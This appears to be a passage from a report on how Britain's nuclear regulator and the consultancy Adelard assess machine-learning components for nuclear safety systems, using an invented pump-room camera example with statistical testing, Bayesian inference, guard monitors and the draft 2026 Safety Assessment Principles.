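The second step had a precedent in Adelard's assessment of the temperature transmitter, but the assessors could specify that device's function mathematically. The fourth step would require deciding what "access" means for a trained model, since assessors could learn little from the source code without the weights, and perhaps the training data too. The report's wider route map, since updated in Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also raised the possibility of replacing the two legs.

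### An illustration: a camera that raises an alarm

In an invented example of how the clauses might apply, a camera watches a pump room and a pre-trained image classifier labels each picture "steam leak" or "normal". A "steam leak" label raises an alarm in the control room. The system is class 3, and the dutyholder wants to claim a pfd of 10⁻², meaning it misses no more than one leak in a hundred. Under the SAPs, designers should avoid complexity, so the dutyholder first has to explain in the safety case why a simpler device, such as a humidity sensor, would not do.

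| Evidence | Leg | What ONR expects | Does the evidence meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where the images came from and who labelled them | PE | Good design practice and a comprehensive specification | Partly: the records show care, but the images cannot define every leak |
| Log of the training process, with versions of code, data and weights | PE | A modern quality management system | Yes, if the supplier controls all three |
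| Supplier's robustness tests with poor light, dirt and camera noise | PE | Tests of every system function | Partly: they cover only the variations the supplier listed |
| Outside review of the supplier's tests | ICBM | Independent assessment of the testing programme | Yes |
| Test images that an outside team collected | ICBM | Independent checking of the finished product | Yes for the conditions in the images, but not "complete" |
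| Static analysis of the code and study of the weights | ICBM | A searching analysis of the final system | Yes for the code, no for the weights |

Which leg the test images support depends on where they come from. AMLAS requires the supplier to hide its verification data from the developers. This is good practice, but a separate team at the same company is not independent of the supplier, so its results would count towards PE. If the outside assessors ran their own robustness tests with different tools, those tests could count as ICBMs.

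The assessors also need two kinds of test set. AMLAS fills its verification data with difficult cases, such as fog combined with low light, to try to make the model fail. This helps reveal faults, but estimating a pfd requires a second set that represents the demands the classifier would meet in use. For 99 per cent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻² or better, the classifier would have to detect all 459 leaks in a representative set. Frames of the same leak are so alike that a thousand of them count as one demand. A pump room is unlikely to have had 459 leaks, so the team would have to stage or simulate most of them and then justify their realism.

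Suppose the classifier misses three leaks and the supplier retrains it with those images. Training can alter any of the weights, so the new model may fail on leaks that the old one detected. According to Adelard's report for ONR, a change to the model or its training data means repeating most of the testing and verification. The assessors therefore cannot carry the 459 results over to the new model. The old test set has also lost much of its value, because the developers have seen some of it and may have fixed the errors on those three images without fixing the wider weakness. The assessors need images of leaks that the developers have not seen.

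Even fixing a bug in the training software raises the question of whether to retrain the classifier. A classifier that kept learning in service would have no stable version to test, and Adelard noted that the SAPs already restrict changes to a safety system's configuration.

### Combining production records with test results

Testing on this scale is expensive, so Adelard looked for a way to give the production evidence some numerical weight. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible pfd, called a prior, and updates it as test results arrive. Few assessors could justify such a detailed starting belief. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one, such as 90 per cent confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result for the question being asked.

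In the pump room, the question is whether the pfd is better than 10⁻². The bleakest prior puts the trusted 90 per cent almost exactly at 10⁻³, the worst value the statement allows, and the remaining 10 per cent just above 10⁻², where a bad classifier has its best chance of passing the tests. After n leaks without a miss, the confidence is at least

(0.9 × 0.999ⁿ) ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

The Bayesian calculation reaches 99 per cent confidence after 265 leaks, instead of the 459 that the conventional calculation requires. If the assessor starts only 50 per cent confident in 10⁻³, however, it takes 508. The conventional calculation limits the chance that a bad system passes the tests, whereas the Bayesian one gives the probability that this system is good, and a sceptical assessor needs more evidence for that. The tests also cannot raise the guaranteed confidence in 10⁻³ above its starting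 figure, because the rest of the prior probability might lie just above 10⁻³.

The method combines the two legs by using PE to set a starting belief, which independent tests then update. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used a similar structure in the safety case templates for autonomous systems that they wrote at Adelard for Britain's Ministry of Defence. Their argument for a machine learning sensor combines confidence from its development with confidence from real and simulated trials. They called the step that joins the two "extremely important and technically challenging". Their templates also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, such as overtraining, tampered data, validation data that does not match the application, and the lack of validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability.

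That last defeater affects the 90 per cent figure for the pump room, since no accepted theory turns a training log into a probability. The method, which Adelard credits with "absolute conservatism", is conservative only among the priors that fit the starting statement. An assessor who puts too much trust in the supplier's records will get an optimistic answer. The calculation also won't reveal an error that both legs share, such as when the supplier and the outside team label their images using the same mistaken description of a steam leak.

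## 2024 to 2026: proposals to adapt or replace the two legs

In September 2024, ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly set out principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, but it shows how the three regulators were thinking. They grade an AI system by how much its failure could affect safety or security, and by how much it does without human involvement.

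If an AI failure could be serious but people have time to check its output, as when AI helps engineers design a safety system, the regulators expect a robust check before anyone acts on it. If there is no time to check, as with AI that optimises a protection algorithm, either the AI must work correctly or a more robust system must limit the damage. The regulators allow more flexibility where failure matters little, but warn about indirect effects. For example, AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine could cause more turbine trips, each of which places a demand on the reactor's safety systems.

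For an AI assistant in a control room, the regulators suggest starting with the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, identifying the clauses that don't fit, and managing the remaining risk by other means. In Britain, this would mean keeping the two legs and addressing what they don't cover.

CNSC, ONR and NRC also say that there is currently no way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. That claim is too strong if it covers statistical testing, which works for a fixed model as long as the test demands match those in the plant. It may be possible to show that they match for one camera in one room, but this is much harder for a robot that moves around a site.

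### Adelard's route map

In March 2026 Adelard completed an updated route map for ONR and a companion report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), both of which ONR has published. In the route map, Adelard rates the relative risk as low for AI that only informs or advises, medium for AI with limited control, and high for full autonomy. Bad advice about a critical operation could still be dangerous, so these ratings are not absolute. A second table combines the effect of a failure with how easily anyone would notice it.

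| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard's table leaves out how often failures happen because this may be hard to estimate for AI. A detector that misses one leak in ten therefore gets the same rating as one that misses one in a thousand. The table can help an inspector decide how closely to look at a system, but not whether the system meets a pfd claim.

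The route map then describes four kinds of deployment, which Adelard would introduce roughly in order of difficulty.

| Deployment | Adelard's examples | Main thing to show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Maintenance predictions, a chat assistant for operators or designers | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| Safety-related and easy to bound | AI that controls an output within hard limits, an AI trip function with a conventional backup | Other components catch or contain its failures |
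| Safety-related and hard to bound | An autonomous system with a safe state, cross-checked by a simpler model | The consequences of failure are tolerable |
| Safety-critical but constrained | No specific application | Restrictions reduce the risk enough without removing the benefit |

In Adelard's route map, research and regulation would advance in three overlapping phases. Phase 1, lasting one to two years, is for identifying the gaps. In phase 2, one to five years out, ONR would update its principles and accept the first AI components for low-integrity uses. Phase 3, three to ten years out, could bring AI into control rooms and make general-purpose AI tools justifiable. Adelard drew up the first route map in 2021, and in 2026 it judged that the nuclear industry was still in the early stages of phase 1. It lists slow regulatory change as a possible obstacle, but also says the pace depends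 on how much the industry wants AI.

### Why less of the case can rest on the model

In the companion report, Adelard expects AI systems to follow the same two-legged approach as other computer-based systems, but finds problems with both legs. Production excellence (PE) reduces faults partly because each stage of development gives engineers a chance to find mistakes from the stage before. This works when they can trace a requirement into the design and then into the code. In a trained model, no group of weights corresponds to a requirement, so good practice would offer less protection even if the standards were mature.

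The independent confidence building measures (ICBMs) consist mostly of testing the model from the outside. For conventional software, testers concentrate on boundary values, such as the temperature at which an alarm should sound, because they can predict what the program does between them. With a trained model, they may not know where the boundaries are, and errors can occur far from them. Someone also has to supply or check the right answer for nearly every test, which limits how many tests are practical.

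Test results can look better than they should when the training and test data come from the same source. Adelard gives the example of a model meant to find anomalies in X-rays that instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive cases. If the developers split one collection of X-rays into training and test sets, the same name appears in both, and the model passes. Images an outside team collects elsewhere could expose the error. This is a good argument for the second leg, provided that the assessors' data is also independent.

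Test results can also go out of date even if the software hasn't changed. A model tends to do best on the kinds of input that were common in its training data, so its error rate may rise as a sensor ages or the plant's operation changes. Replacing a camera may be enough to make the old test data unsuitable. When developers retrain a model, presenting the same data in a different order can significantly change the result. Adelard therefore wants operators to work out before deployment how they will notice such changes and how much of the justification they will then repeat.

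It concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software. The operator must instead justify the whole system, and can argue that the plant tolerates the AI's failures, that other components prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. In the last case, British operators must still show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The three regulators' paper gives the example of AI that handles hazardous material in a glove box, where the reduced radiation dose to workers may far outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the box.

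### Guarding the model with something simpler

Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor:

- An environment monitor checks that the inputs are of the kind the model was built for. This is easy for a temperature range but hard for "normal lighting", and a monitor trained to recognise unfamiliar images has many of the same weaknesses as the model.
- A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the model. Adelard warns against treating a model's own confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.
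- A behaviour monitor keeps the outputs within limits known to be safe.

The behaviour monitor fits best with ONR's existing rules. Suppose an AI adjusts a valve to save energy, and a simple conventional device stops the valve from leaving its safe range. The dutyholder could then apply both legs to the limiting device and make no safety claim for the AI. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe, so the dutyholder would still have to show that the AI was useful.

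This arrangement helps much less with AI whose job is to detect something. The pump-room camera from the earlier example has only two outputs, "steam leak" and "normal", and its dangerous error is to output "normal" when there is a leak. No limit on the outputs would catch that error. A humidity sensor might, but then the dutyholder has to explain why it needs the camera. The camera is probably easiest to defend as an addition that may spot a leak earlier, while the safety claim relies on the sensor. Even then, frequent false alarms could cancel out the benefit.

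Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take a similar position in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that traditional assurance needs a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with layers of less complex systems, some conventionally engineered. Because a guard may itself need machine learning to perceive its surroundings, such as the other vehicles around a self-driving car, they accept that some assurance of the models is also necessary. Bloomfield was also the first author of Adelard's 2021 report, so the agreement between these works is not independent confirmation.

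A person can also act as the guard, but only with enough time and information to recognise an error. Adelard warns that organisations often keep a "human-in-the-loop" mainly to take the blame. In its draft principles for 2026, ONR says that operators of power reactors should not normally need to intervene for about 30 minutes to deliver a critical safety function. A human supervisor therefore cannot make up for unreliable AI in a fast-acting protection system.

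### What replacing the legs would mean

The proposal to replace the legs is a single line in an appendix to the route map, where Adelard recommends that ONR consider finer-grained use of claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) and property-based approaches "to replace PE/ICBMs". Elsewhere, the route map refers to aligning a new AI framework with current practices, including PE and ICBMs. According to the companion report, issued the same day, AI is expected to follow the two legs. Replacement is therefore a subject for research rather than Adelard's settled policy.

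The main text of the route map describes how the industry would build the new framework. It would agree on a set of principles for AI, such as security and human oversight, and turn each into a claim. It would then divide the claims into smaller ones until it was clear what evidence each needed and where that evidence would be hard to get. Adelard adds that meeting the principles would not guarantee that a system was safe.

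For the pump-room camera, the claim is that the system misses no more than one steam leak in a hundred. In a two-legged case, the dutyholder groups the evidence for this claim largely by whether the supplier or an outside team produced it.

In a property-based case, the dutyholder starts with the claim and asks what has to be true for it to hold. The system misses a leak only if at least one of three things goes wrong. With invented limits, the chances are:

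- The camera does not capture a recognisable picture of the leak: 0.3 per cent.
- The model labels a recognisable picture "normal": 0.5 per cent.
- The alarm does not reach the control room: 0.2 per cent.

The chance of a miss is at most the sum of the three limits, or 1 per cent, even if the failures are related. Each limit becomes a smaller claim with its own evidence, such as a survey of the camera's view, a set of test images, or reliability records for the wiring. The dutyholder also has to justify the definition of a leak and show that the limits will still hold as the room and equipment age.

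This layout makes it obvious that tests on a library of clear images support only the second limit and do not show whether the camera can see behind a pump. Careful assessors would also find this gap in a two-legged case, but the division into legs does not direct them to it.

The extra detail requires more testing. A test of the whole chain, from a staged leak to an alarm, needs 459 successes in a row to support the original claim with 99 per cent confidence, whereas testing the model alone against its tighter limit of 0.5 per cent needs 919. Also, 99 per cent confidence in each of the three limits guarantees only 97 per cent confidence that all three hold. The advantage is that the dutyholder can replace the alarm wiring and renew the evidence for that part alone, if the change affects nothing else.

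Keeping the legs exactly as they are would leave ONR without this explicit link between each piece of evidence and the claim, and inspectors without a stated reason why a particular technique supports a particular pfd. Replacing the legs would remove other protections. CAE has no rule about who gathers the evidence, so a supplier could support every claim itself. A set of claims also covers only the properties someone thought to include, whereas careful production gives some protection against problems nobody anticipated. ONR would also need a new version of its rule that the dutyholder must re-examine the production process when independent checks find many faults.

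ONR can get most of the benefit of replacing the two legs without replacing them. Adelard used CAE and property-based checks inside the ICBM leg when it assessed the temperature transmitter. Assessors could do the same for a trained model, and ONR could require evidence from outside the supplier for every important claim. That would make it easier to see what the evidence proves while keeping the independence that makes the ICBM leg valuable.

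Independence will need more attention because AI is also entering the development process. Adelard expects bought-in products to contain more and more code written by language models, and the route map lists writing or analysing safety documents as a possible low-risk use of AI. If the assessors check code with the same model the supplier used to write it, both may miss the same fault. ONR already prefers the assessors to use different methods from the supplier's, so the assessors should also find out which AI tools the supplier used.

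### What ONR has done

ONR has explored AI mainly through regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through trial applications before anyone seeks approval for a real one. In 2023 it published the results of a pilot with the Environment Agency, for which Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases. ONR (2025) announced a government award of £261,028 for a second project, on computer vision and data classification, to run from September 2025 to March 2026. According to its funding proposal, ONR was also chairing work on an International Atomic Energy Agency document about the safety and security of AI in the nuclear industry.

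After the second project, ONR (2026) concluded that Britain's outcome-focused framework is well suited to accommodating AI, and that safety depends on how each application is designed and implemented. This conclusion is compatible with Adelard's pessimism about AI components, because the framework lets a dutyholder propose almost any argument, including one that relies little on the AI. An inspector must still be convinced by the argument. ONR plans to handle specific applications through its normal processes.

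ONR also opened a consultation on new Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) on 27 July, which was due to close on 18 September, with the final version expected in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The draft replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems" to recognise systems that depend on programmable logic as well as software, such as chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture (ONR, consultation document, 2026). The change was not about AI, which the consultation document mentions only to say that ONR used it, with human oversight, to help draft the principles.

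The new principle, EDS.21, does not mention AI either, though it would cover a trained model that runs as software in a safety system. It keeps the substance of both legs but drops their names. ONR now asks for a "good production approach", based on appropriate standards and a quality management system, and for independent assessment of "the production process and the resulting safety system design". The amount of assessment still depends on the reliability claimed.

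The principle no longer lists a comprehensive testing programme as part of good production or calls for a "searching analysis" of the final system. The independent assessment also has a narrower purpose. It is now meant to build confidence that the risk of systematic failure has been minimised, whereas under the 2014 SAPs it was meant to judge whether the system was fit for purpose. The new wording partly settles Adelard's question about what each leg has to prove, since it makes the second leg mainly a check on how well the first has worked.

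For machine learning, assessing the "design" may not be enough. Inspectors can learn little about which leaks a neural network will miss from its structure and the code that runs it, because that depends on the weights. They would need guidance that the assessment must cover the trained model and its data. ONR has said it is open to another revision of the SAPs for topics that need more time. It could also add the guidance to TAG 46, which ONR says is due for its next major review in December 2026.
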